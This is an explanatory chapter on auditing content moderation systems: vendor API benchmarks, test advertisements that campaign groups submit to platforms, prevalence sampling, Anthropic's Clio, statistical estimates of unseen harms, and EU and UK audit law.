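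OpenAI's low recall here is largely due to the threshold. Its AUROC for self-harm was 0.95, so it ranked the images well, but it gave most of the harmful ones scores below 0.5. The same was true for sexual content, where its AUROC was 0.92. Only some of the services' limitations persist at every threshold, such as those for stereotypes, where all three services had an AUROC just below 0.5. Giakoumoglou and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that the limitations persist at every threshold.

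Some of the missed images were borderline. When the researchers treated mildly harmful images as safe, OpenAI's recall rose from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content and from 14.9% to 19.7% for self-harm, but stereotype detection still failed. The labels for stereotypes and hate are less certain than those for violence or sex because the eight labellers, who all had a Greek cultural background, agreed less about them.

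ShieldGemma's precision for sexual content was 10%. About 12% of the images were sexually explicit, so flagging images at random would give a precision of about 12%. A model built for moderation should do better than that, and the way the researchers ran ShieldGemma may partly explain the result.

The study suggests that the services did badly because their developers had trained them mostly on real photographs. This is plausible, but without a matching set of real harmful photographs, the study can't separate the effect of synthetic images from general weakness in a category.

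### Coverage gaps and performance gaps

The simpler explanation for OpenAI's two worst results in the table is that it has no specific categories for hate or stereotypes in images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues note that ShieldGemma also lacks these categories, so they used the highest score from any category for both. A service has a coverage gap when its developers never claimed to detect a category, and a performance gap when they claimed to but the service detects it badly.

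A buyer can easily overlook a gap in what a moderation service covers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduces a model that accepts text and images, and lists hate among its categories. A separate OpenAI guide warns that developers need to know which categories apply to which kind of input. According to *OpenAI Moderation API*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, the hate, harassment and illicit activity categories apply only to text, while sexual content, violence and self-harm apply to both text and images. For an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 in the text-only categories. A dating app that screens profile photos could therefore receive a hate score of 0 for a swastika and wrongly conclude that the photo was safe.

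Text services have coverage gaps too. Hartmann and colleagues list only four categories for Microsoft's service: two for sexual content, one for offensive language and one for profanity. A polite sentence that dehumanises a minority arguably falls outside all four, so a coverage gap partly explains Microsoft's recall of 36.1% on ToxiGen. Amazon and OpenAI both listed hate speech as a text category, so their misses on the same dataset are performance gaps.

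Rekognition's result for hateful images is harder to classify. It flagged 16 of 234, all correctly. A category limited to a few well-known symbols would produce this pattern, but the study doesn't report what the 16 images had in common.

The two kinds of gap need different remedies. For self-harm images, an OpenAI customer could try a lower threshold and measure how many false alarms it causes. For hateful images, no threshold on the hate score would help, so the customer would need another tool. Users are equally exposed in both cases, so an audit should report recall for every category the customer needs, including those the vendor doesn't list.

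### Test data that vendors may have seen

Public datasets make audits cheap and easy to repeat, but vendors can train on them. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had done so, because its service scored 92.2% on the dataset that the later paper calls Civil Comments. It scored only 70.4% on ToxiGen. The longer comments in Civil Comments may explain part of this difference, since they seemed easier for all the services to classify. Amazon hasn't disclosed its training data.

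The evidence about Perspective is similar. Jigsaw reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data, and the auditors got 0.972 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published. Perspective scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. A customer who saw only Jigsaw's figures would expect far better results on implicit hate than the service delivered. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* likewise reports tests on well-known public data, including a set of Jigsaw comments and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

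Training on test data normally raises scores, so it makes good results less trustworthy but doesn't excuse bad ones. If Perspective had been trained on ToxiGen, missing three quarters of the dataset's hateful items would be even more worrying. HateCheck's test cases have also been public for years, so an auditor needs to write new ones before crediting a service for passing.

### Which versions still run

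An audit also describes a service at one moment. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments twice in 2024, a few months apart, and got consistent results. But Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw didn't disclose which version of their model was running, so an outsider couldn't have known whether it had been updated.

OpenAI's documentation listed a model called text-moderation-001. On September 26, 2024, about five weeks after the audit's last experiment, OpenAI released a successor, omni-moderation-latest, which it describes as more accurate. The audit's figures for OpenAI were therefore out of date before the paper appeared in 2025. OpenAI's current guide describes the newer model, but two tests of omni-moderation-latest may involve different models because "latest" isn't a fixed version. Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't give a version for OpenAI or Rekognition.

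According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain available until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another one. Researchers have long used Perspective's scores as a standard measure of toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for measuring toxicity.

The 2024 figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft may no longer apply, even where the product has kept its name. Customers can repeat the tests, since the datasets are public and the method needs only black-box access. Repeating them after every announced update, and occasionally between updates, would also catch a gap that a vendor had closed and later reopened.

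### Harms that the auditors left out

Black-box audits have found failures in commercial services without the vendors' help, but only for harms that someone had already named. The 2024 and 2025 audits covered English hate speech against a fixed list of groups, and the image study covered five familiar categories. HateCheck drew on interviews with civil society groups for knowledge that developers might lack, but only one of the 29 abilities it tests concerned implicit hate, which turned out to be one of the services' main weaknesses.

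Hartmann and colleagues list no fraud category for any of the five services. OpenAI's newer model has an illicit-activity category, which eesel AI says covers instructions for illegal acts. An advertisement recruiting money launderers contains no such instructions, and none of these audits would have shown whether a service flags it.

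## Test advertisements submitted by campaign groups

Campaign groups test moderation on live platforms by submitting advertisements that plainly break the rules and recording whether the platform approves them. This shows what finally happens to a harmful item, which tests through developer interfaces don't. Because platforms review advertisements before showing them, the testers can withdraw approved ones before the public sees them.

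Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, has run many of these tests with partner organisations. Its researchers typically put each prohibited statement into a plain image or short video and submit it as an advertisement with a future publication date. They delete the advertisement after the platform approves or rejects it.

### Facebook in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kenya

In 2022, Global Witness tested Facebook with hate speech in three countries:

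| Country | Language | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12 | 12 |
| Kenya | Swahili | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya | English | 10 | 7 at first, 3 after edits |

For the first test, Global Witness (2022) used real examples of hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The examples came from a report by United Nations investigators and included calls for killing (*Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide*, full text republished by Progressive Voice, 2022). Facebook had increased its reviewers who spoke the country's languages from two in early 2015 to 99 by the end of 2018 (The Diplomat, 2022). After the results came out, Facebook told the Associated Press that it had invested in Burmese-language technology and built a team of Burmese speakers.

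In Ethiopia, Global Witness worked with Foxglove, a legal non-profit, and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. All 12 statements had already appeared as Facebook posts, and people had reported each one as a violation, according to Global Witness's *‘Now is the time to kill’*. A Meta spokesperson said that Facebook should not have approved the advertisements and that "both machines and people make mistakes". A week later, the group submitted two more examples in Amharic, and Facebook approved both within hours.

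Global Witness set up an innocuous account and a news page for the Kenyan test, according to Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections*. Facebook objected to three of the English advertisements, but only for profanity and bad grammar. After the researchers corrected these problems, Facebook approved the advertisements, although they still contained clear hate speech.

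Meta replied that it had Swahili-speaking teams and "proactive detection technology", according to the Associated Press story *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*, published by WHYY. Meta had also said that it had taken action on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya in six months. Like Meta's 96.2% figure for terrorist material, this number leaves out whatever the company didn't find. Global Witness then resubmitted two of the advertisements, and Facebook approved them again.

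Meta executive Nick Clegg later wrote that the Kenyan findings had helped the company improve its AI systems to find "the same or similar content", according to Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022). A repeat test needs new examples, because Facebook may have stored the old ones for matching.

### Mixed results since 2022

Other platforms have sometimes done much better. These are later results, all from tests around elections:

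| Test | Approved |
|---|---|
| Ireland, May 2024 | TikTok 16 of 16, YouTube 2 of 16, X none of 16 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | TikTok and YouTube none |
| United States, October 2024 | TikTok 4 of 8 |
| Ireland, November 2024 | TikTok 8 of 14 in Irish, 3 of 14 in English |
| Germany, February 2025 | X 10 of 10, Meta 5 of 10 |
| Brazil, August 2026 | Facebook 8 of 14 |

Global Witness ran the first four tests, using election disinformation. Its *TikTok performed worst in new test*, which covers the first Irish test, reports that X and YouTube did well after failing earlier tests. The group also published its UK result, where no advertisement got through, so it doesn't publicise only failures.

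TikTok improved in English on its second Irish test, after telling the group that it had changed how it moderated political advertisements. But Global Witness (2024) argues that even three approvals were too many for such an easy test. TikTok bans all political advertising, so it only had to recognise that an advertisement concerned an election, not that its claim was false. Fortune (2024) reports that Facebook also did better than it had on a similar American test two years earlier.

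Ekō, a group that campaigns on corporate responsibility, ran the German test using ads with hate speech against Muslims and Jews. *X, Meta Approved Antisemitic and Anti-Muslim Ads Targeting German Voters Before Election* (Swindle, 2025) reports the results, which show that these failures also occur in widely spoken languages and large markets.

In the most recent test, *Brazil* (2026), Amnesty International submitted 14 advertisements with false claims and one neutral advertisement about the election, all in Brazilian Portuguese. Facebook approved eight of the false ones. It stopped the other six, and the neutral one, because the account holder had not confirmed their identity, which Meta requires for political advertising. Since the identity rule also stopped the neutral advertisement, which serves as a control, the six rejections are not evidence that Facebook recognised disinformation.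 The eight approvals point to two failures, since Facebook should have stopped those advertisements under the identity rule even if it couldn't tell that they were false.

### What eight approvals out of eight can establish

Meta objected that Amnesty's sample was "very small", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *ONG alerta Meta sobre falha em detectar anúncios com desinformação no Facebook*. A small sample can't give a precise rate, but it can rule out good performance. Suppose Facebook approves a proportion $p$ of a certain kind of prohibited advertisement, and its decisions are independent. The probability that it approves all $n$ in a test is $p^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the approval rate:

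$$p_L = 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad 0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.69.$$

The Myanmar result, eight approvals out of eight, suggests that Facebook approved at least 69% of such advertisements, so its recall was at most 31%. At an approval rate of 69%, all eight would be approved only one time in twenty, and less often at lower rates. If recall had been 90%, the chance of eight misses would have been one in 100 million.

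The 12 approvals in Ethiopia give a lower bound of 78% on the approval rate. In Kenya, Facebook approved 17 of the 20 advertisements as first submitted, which gives a lower bound of about 66%. Eight of Amnesty's 14 advertisements were approved, which gives a lower bound of about 33%.

The test items were not a random sample of the advertisements they represent, although all these figures depend on that assumption. For Ethiopia, Global Witness picked some of the worst examples it could find, so the 78% can't be applied to all Amharic hate speech. This choice makes the failure more serious, because these examples should have been among the easiest to recognise. Subtler hate speech would probably get through at least as often.

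It is also doubtful that the approvals were independent. If they were, TikTok's 16 approvals in the first Irish test would give a lower bound of 83% on its approval rate. But TikTok said that its systems had correctly identified all 16 advertisements and that a moderator had then approved them by mistake. If one person made the same mistake 16 times, the test is closer to a single observation, for which the lower bound is only 5%. A single cause could also make the true approval rate higher than the lower bound. If Facebook had no working hate speech classifier for Burmese advertisements, for example, it might have approved nearly all of them.

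### Whole languages with little protection

The 2022 tests revealed failures that an English-language audit such as Hartmann and colleagues' could not have found. Facebook already prohibited hate speech, so the change of language was a covariate shift rather than a new category of harm.

The second Irish test gives the clearest evidence that language itself matters, because it used the same 14 statements in Irish and English. TikTok approved three in both languages, five only in Irish and none only in English. If language made no difference, each of those five would have been equally likely to get through only in English, and the chance of all five getting through only in Irish would be one in 32. A plausible cause is that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Irish, as it had itself reported.

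In 2022, YouTube rejected every disinformation advertisement in an American test but approved every one in a Brazilian test conducted at the same time, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. The false claims were very similar, so their content probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the tests differed in both language and country, so the results can't show whether YouTube's software was worse in Portuguese or the company devoted more effort to the American election.

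An OOD detector might have sent the Burmese advertisements to a human reviewer, but it might also have flagged harmless ones, as the Mahalanobis detector did with Swahili conversations. Facebook's advertising review made the opposite error in Kenya, where it approved all ten hateful Swahili advertisements. None of the 2022 tests included harmless advertisements in the same languages, so a platform that rejected all Swahili text would have received a perfect score.

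### A decision without an explanation

An approval shows that the review process failed, but not which part of it. The classifier might have given the advertisement a low score, the platform might have set its threshold too high, or a reviewer might have overruled a correct flag. After the first Irish test, an outsider might have concluded that TikTok's classifier had a blind spot, but TikTok claimed that the classifier had worked every time. Outsiders can't check this claim because they can't see the scores or the reviewer's decision.

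Rejections can be just as misleading. In Kenya, the researchers learned why Facebook had rejected three advertisements only because it gave a reason and they could test that reason by editing the text. If they had stopped after the first round, they might have assumed that Facebook had detected the hate speech in all three. X's perfect result in Ireland is similarly ambiguous. According to Global Witness, X halted all 16 advertisements and suspended the account "due to a policy violation", so it may have based its decision on the account as much as on each text.

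### Advertisements and ordinary posts

Facebook says it holds advertisements to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts. Global Witness concludes that if Facebook can't detect hate speech in advertisements, it is even less likely to detect it in posts. This is reasonable if both go through the same detection software, but stricter rules don't guarantee better detection. A platform also has different information about the two, because it reviews an advertisement before the public sees it, whereas users can report a post once it is online.

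The 12 Ethiopian statements allow a rough comparison between Facebook's handling of posts and its advertising review. Seven were no longer on Facebook after people had reported them as posts. If Facebook removed all seven, its handling of posts worked better than its advertising review, which stopped none, but user reports helped it find the posts. The other five remained online, which suggests that even reported hate speech often stayed up.

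Following real posts is more direct and doesn't require researchers to write or submit hate speech. In Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, researchers followed 232 hateful Facebook posts to see whether Facebook removed them without a report from the researchers, then tested its reporting and appeals systems. But researchers who start with posts they can see online miss those that Facebook blocked immediately, so this method can underestimate how much Facebook catches.

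Platforms also object that approval isn't their final check. TikTok told Global Witness that it may review an advertisement again after enough people have seen it or someone has reported it. Meta told Amnesty that it uses several layers of detection before and after publication, according to MetroToday's *Brasile, otto spot falsi superano i filtri*. Because the testers withdraw their advertisements, they can't measure these later checks.

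Prohibited advertisements sometimes get past the first review and reach the public. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 such advertisements that had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. This is stronger evidence of exposure than the approval of a test advertisement that is then withdrawn. The count can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because outsiders don't know how many similar advertisements Meta stopped.

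### Ethical and contractual limits

The testers' main ethical duty is to keep harmful material from the public. Scheduling the advertisements for a future date gives them time to cancel, but a mistake could show a call for violence to thousands of people. Human reviewers may also have to read the text. In its reports on Myanmar and Ethiopia, Global Witness withheld the exact wording but offered it to researchers on request, which limits the spread of the material while letting others check the work.

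Testers also have to break platforms' rules by knowingly submitting prohibited content, sometimes through accounts created for the purpose. Amnesty's advertisements lacked a declaration that both Meta's policies and Brazilian electoral law require for political advertising. Researchers' legal rights to platform data do not include permission to submit such material. Platforms can respond by suspending the account, as happened in Ireland and the UK. This may prevent the researchers from finishing the test or make later rejections depend on the account's history.

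These risks make it hard to submit thousands of advertisements, so testers must choose a few carefully. They can answer some questions with harmless advertisements that break a platform's rules. In its second Irish test, Global Witness submitted an advertisement that correctly stated the election date, which TikTok prohibited only because it bans political advertising. TikTok approved the Irish version, and the researchers let it go live without spreading false information. But testers can learn little from a single harmless advertisement about later checks on dangerous ones, partly because viewers have little reason to report a correct date.

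## Searching unflagged content for harms that nobody listed

Test advertisements and public datasets can reveal only harms that somebody thought to include. Adding more items doesn't help if they all come from the same list of harms.

An auditor can avoid depending on a list of harms by randomly sampling posts the system let through. If one published post in 10,000 recruits money launderers, about one in 10,000 sampled posts will too, whether or not the auditor expected it. But the sample has to be large, and the people or models that review it have to recognise a harm that nobody described to them.

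### How many posts to review

Suppose a harm makes up a share $p$ of posts. Each randomly chosen post has a probability of $1-p$ of being something else, so the probability that a sample of $n$ posts contains at least one example is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of posts | Chance of an example among 10,000 posts | Posts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
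| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million |

An auditor needs to review about $3/p$ random posts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a rare harm, where $p$ is the harm's share of all posts. If reviewers who would recognise the harm find no examples in 300,000 random posts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its share is below about 1 in 100,000. At thirty seconds per post, that review would take 2,500 hours.

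Harms that nobody listed can be very rare. In *When Rules Fall Short*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often TikTok users saw kinds of clickbait that the platform's policy didn't yet cover. These videos made up about 0.0047% of sampled views in April 2025, or 1 in 21,000. A tester would need about 64,000 random views for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the 0.0047% combines several new kinds of clickbait, each kind was rarer still.

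These sample sizes are minimums. A reviewer may dismiss a single strange post, so the sample may need to include several examples of the same harm. If the harm appears in 1 in 100,000 posts, a 95% chance of including at least three examples requires about 630,000 posts. If reviewers recognise only half of the examples they see, every figure in the last column doubles.

### Prevalence sampling at Meta and YouTube

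Large platforms already review random samples to estimate prevalence, which Meta defines as the share of content views that showed violating content. Its reviewers label each sampled view as violating or not. Meta estimated that hate speech accounted for 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021.

Unlike proactive rates such as Meta's 96.2% for terrorist material, prevalence includes violations that automated tools and users both missed. Meta conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that a "proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing".

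However, the reviewers compare each post with the company's existing policies, so a harmful post that breaks no written rule counts as acceptable. YouTube's equivalent measure, the Violative View Rate, rose slightly after YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Similar gambling videos had presumably appeared in earlier samples, where reviewers counted them as acceptable. Google's *Transparency Report* says that the rate will rise if the guidelines expand to cover a new type of content.

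The samples may therefore contain unlisted harms that the published rates leave out. A platform could look for them by also asking reviewers whether each post seems harmful in a way that the rules don't cover.

Some harms would remain hard to find. Meta's measure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. For rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, which was 0.05% of Facebook views for terrorist propaganda in late 2021. A harm that made up 1 in 100,000 views would be at one-fiftieth of that limit. Sampling views also gives less weight to posts few people see. If recruitment posts make up 1 in 10,000 posts but get a tenth of the average audience, they account for only 1 in 100,000 views.

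### Samples that follow the classifier's score

YouTube also sorts videos into groups by a classifier's risk score and samples views more heavily from the riskier groups. Google paid a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives a hypothetical example, close to YouTube's practice, with a daily sample of 4,000 views. The lowest-risk group makes up 80% of all views but 52.5% of the sample, while the highest-risk group makes up 1% of all views and 6.4% of the sample.

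This makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise, and Barnett calls the method statistically sound. But it makes blind spots harder to find, because a harm that the classifier overlooks has a low score. If a new harm made up 1 in 100,000 views, all in the lowest-risk group, the daily sample in Barnett's example would have a 2.6% chance of including it, compared with 3.9% for a simple random sample of the same size. Over 90 days, the chances would rise to about 91% and 97%. YouTube therefore probably samples enough views to find such a harm within a quarter, if it lasts that long and a reviewer notices it. Barnett did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

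Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses a more finely graded version. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, sample each item in proportion to

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C$ is the number of views that day, $s$ is the classifier's risk score, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how much views and risk count. If both are 1, an item with a score of 0.9 is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one with a score of 0.01.

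To correct for this, the calculation gives more weight to sampled items that were less likely to be chosen. The estimated rate is then right on average, but most samples will still contain no examples of a rare, low-scoring harm. In three policy areas, the method increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, but those were violations of existing policies. An auditor looking for unlisted harms could set $\gamma$ to 0 for part of the sample, so that the risk score has no influence there.

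A language model now labels Pinterest's samples at about 5% of the cost of human review. The whole system handles over a million items a day, so sample size is becoming less of an obstacle. But the model's instructions contain the written policy, so the system still measures the rate of known violations. Meta is also using AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

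### What EY checked

Meta promised an independent assessment of its enforcement figures in August 2020, chose the accounting firm EY the following year and published the results in May 2022, according to Sarang's *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (2020). EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and Meta's internal controls over them. In EY's opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), the controls were suitably designed and Meta had calculated the figures fairly.

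EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's policies or how Meta identified and labelled violations. It also gave no opinion on the appendix describing Meta's sampling method. Suppose reviewers examined 100,000 views and labelled 25 as hate speech. EY's opinion would support Meta's calculation of a published rate of 0.025% from those labels. That calculation would still be correct if the reviewers had missed another 25 examples.

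As one of its controls, Meta (2022) says it computes its metrics at least twice, using separate software, and compares the results. This can catch a programming error, but not a wrong label that both calculations use. Meta's own summary, Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, reports that the metrics were "fairly stated". A customer could easily mistake that for evidence that Facebook finds most harmful content.

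### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these main steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task that the user requested.
2. Another model turns each summary into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means groups nearby vectors into clusters.
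3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that staff can move from broad topics to narrow ones.

On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 300,000 would cost roughly $150.

To look for failures in Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high concern but few flags suggested missed misuse, and the researchers found three examples:

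- The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content.
- They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.
- They flagged 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

The last two percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. Anthropic's rules already prohibited explicit content, so the translations show a performance gap in a known category rather than a new harm. Clio came closer to finding an unlisted harm when it revealed a network of accounts all generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time had nothing to flag.

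A few harmful conversations can go unnoticed in a large harmless cluster because they barely raise its average score. In a cluster of 1,000 requests for job advertisements, ten might be for recruiting money launderers. If Claude scores those ten 5 and the rest 1, the cluster's average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 off their published chart to make it easier to read. They acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

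Clio could also share a classifier's blind spot. If it summarises a fraudulent request only as "write a job advertisement", the later steps can't distinguish it from a legitimate one. A language model also produces the concern score, which the researchers treated as correct when they judged the classifiers. If both the model and the classifiers fail to recognise a harm, its cluster will have a low concern score and few flags, like a harmless cluster.

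### Asking a model to name the harm

Grouping texts by similarity can hide even large categories. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tried ordinary clustering on advertisements for illegal goods and services from Twitter and search engines. The clustering put hacking, counterfeit goods and fraud in one cluster, and surrogacy, gambling and pornography in another. An embedding, like a classifier's features, can leave out the distinction an auditor needs.

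They got better results by asking a language model to name the illegal activity in each text, then asking it to group the names. The instructions made a large difference:

| Instructions | Different names | New categories after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| List of known categories, with permission to add others | 197 | 2 |
| No list | 2,909 | 8 |

The eight new categories included usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. The model mostly stayed close to the list even though it was allowed to go beyond it, and human reviewers with a policy document might do the same. However, the model only had to name the illegal activity in each text, which is easier than finding the few illegal advertisements among ordinary posts.

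Another of their experiments tested that first step. A model caught 91% of money-laundering promotions when its instructions included examples of them, but 76% when the examples covered only other harms. With no examples, it caught 85%, so examples of other harms may have narrowed what it looked for. For seven of the twelve categories, leaving out the relevant examples lowered the detection rate by less than six percentage points.

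False alarms would be a bigger problem in a random sample. In a test with equal numbers of illegal and harmless texts, the method of Wu and colleagues wrongly flagged 8.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a search of 300,000 random posts for a harm present in 1 in 100,000 would produce about three real examples and nearly 25,000 false flags. Reviewers would need to group or rank the flagged posts before reading them.

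TikTok has deployed a system of this kind. According to Yu and colleagues at TikTok, a language model first judges whether a video goes against the purpose of a broad policy, such as the one on clickbait, and then checks whether the detailed rules already cover it. If they don't, the system groups the video with similar ones and drafts a new rule for people to review. The existing classifier helps with the second step, because a video that the language model rates as suspicious but the classifier rates as normal is more likely to fall outside the existing rules. Clio's comparison of concern scores and flags relies on the same kind of disagreement.

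The new process took an average of 7.7 days from discovery to an updated policy, compared with 25.8 days by hand. In a live test, a classifier trained under the updated clickbait policy reduced new clickbait's share of views from 0.0047% to about 0.0040%, a modest reduction of about 15%.

The system also searches only within broad issues that TikTok already recognises. If a video fits none of them, the system treats it as normal at the first step and doesn't examine it further. By contrast, a monitoring system at Anthropic receives a list of potential harms but must also flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't describe. It might catch a request to recruit money launderers, but probably not an advertisement that reads like an honest one.

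### Estimating how much remains unseen

After a search, an auditor will want to know how many violations belong to kinds that the sample didn't contain. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives an answer based on the kinds that appeared exactly once. If a random sample contains $N$ violating items and $N_1$ kinds appear only once, the estimated share of violating items that belong to unseen kinds is

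$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

To see why, consider what happens if we remove one item from the sample. The remaining items will include none of its kind only if that kind appeared once in the full sample. The share of items whose kind appeared only once therefore estimates the chance that the next violation will be of a new kind.

If 12 kinds appear exactly once among 2,000 violating items, the estimated share of violating items that belong to unseen kinds is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. On the imaginary platform with 10,000 harmful posts, that would be about 60 posts. Chance could easily have produced five or nineteen such kinds, so the true share might be from about 0.2% to 1%. The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen kinds, but the posts are probably spread over several rarer kinds, because a single kind with a 0.6% share would almost certainly have appeared in the sample.

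The estimate requires a random sample of violations. If 0.1% of posts are harmful, reviewers must examine about two million posts to find 2,000 violations. Taking the 2,000 from posts that the system flagged would require far less work, but the result would apply only to harms that the system flags, not to its blind spots.

The result also depends on how finely reviewers divide violations into kinds. If they file six of the 12 unusual items under "other fraud", along with many other items, the estimate falls to 0.3%. The estimate could instead be too high if an auditor uses names like the 2,909 that Wu and colleagues' model produced, because different wordings for the same activity would look like separate kinds. The count also misses any harm that reviewers don't recognise.

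### Bursts and restricted access

Both calculations assume that the sample represents the whole period of interest, but new harms often arrive in bursts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found two coordinated spam campaigns on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

Suppose a harm makes up 1 in 100,000 posts over a year, but all of it appears on one day. An auditor who takes 10,000 posts from one randomly chosen day has only a 1 in 365 chance of choosing the right day. Taking about 27 posts every day brings the chance of finding the harm back to 9.5%. Sampling only a few days can distort the Good-Turing estimate too. A kind that arrives in bursts tends to appear many times or not at all, so fewer kinds appear exactly once and the estimate is too low.

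Outside auditors often can't take such samples, because unflagged content includes private messages and other personal information. Clio's usual privacy protections also discard small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output. A harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear in only about ten of a million, so with that cutoff Clio would discard even a cluster that contained all ten.

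Anthropic turns off this size limit for safety investigations, but only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Unless a law gives outside auditors access, they have to ask the company to run the search. The company could report the kinds of harm it found without revealing any conversations, but the auditors would have to trust its staff to recognise harms that the company's classifiers had missed.

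## Audits required by law in the EU and the UK

Where a law gives outside auditors access, they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give the auditor access to their systems. The UK's scheme covers only terrorism and child sexual abuse, and lets the regulator order a platform to use an automated detection tool only if the tool has met minimum standards of accuracy.

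### Who audits a platform in the EU

The EU duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. To counter this, Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result. It also bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

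The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, the platform should not influence the auditor's conclusions or choice of methods and tests.

Under the independence rules, a firm that a platform pays to test its moderation system for internal purposes, even once, has provided a non-audit service. A firm that ran held-out category tests for a platform in March therefore probably couldn't audit it in September. This exclusion is reasonable because the firm might otherwise have to judge its own earlier work, but it rules out some of the people who know the system best. The auditor can hire subcontractors with similar skills if they are independent too. Firms that audit the platform's accounts remain eligible.

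California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, creates a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a buyer check who an auditor is, but the buyer still has to find out what the auditor tested.

### Passing the platform's own benchmarks

An EU auditor reaches a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion on each legal obligation. Each conclusion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the European Commission describes as high but not absolute confidence that the audit hasn't missed an error or omission. One obligation may involve dozens of harm categories, so a single positive conclusion can cover some that the platform detects well and others that it barely detects.

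The auditor also needs a standard to judge the platform against. According to the recitals, the platform should hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor should base its criteria on them. Suppose a platform's taxonomy has 20 categories, none of them for money-laundering recruitment, and its benchmark is 90% recall in each. The platform can meet that benchmark even if it misses every recruitment post.

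An auditor who notices the omission can comment on the benchmark. But if the platform meets its own benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments" under the recitals. A serious blind spot could therefore appear in the audit report as a suggestion for improvement.

An auditor can be stricter by using the DSA's separate requirement that very large platforms assess the risk that their services will spread illegal content. Money laundering is a crime throughout the EU, so an auditor could argue that a platform that never considered it had failed to assess its risks properly, which would justify a negative conclusion. The auditor would have to interpret the law as well as check the platform's figures.

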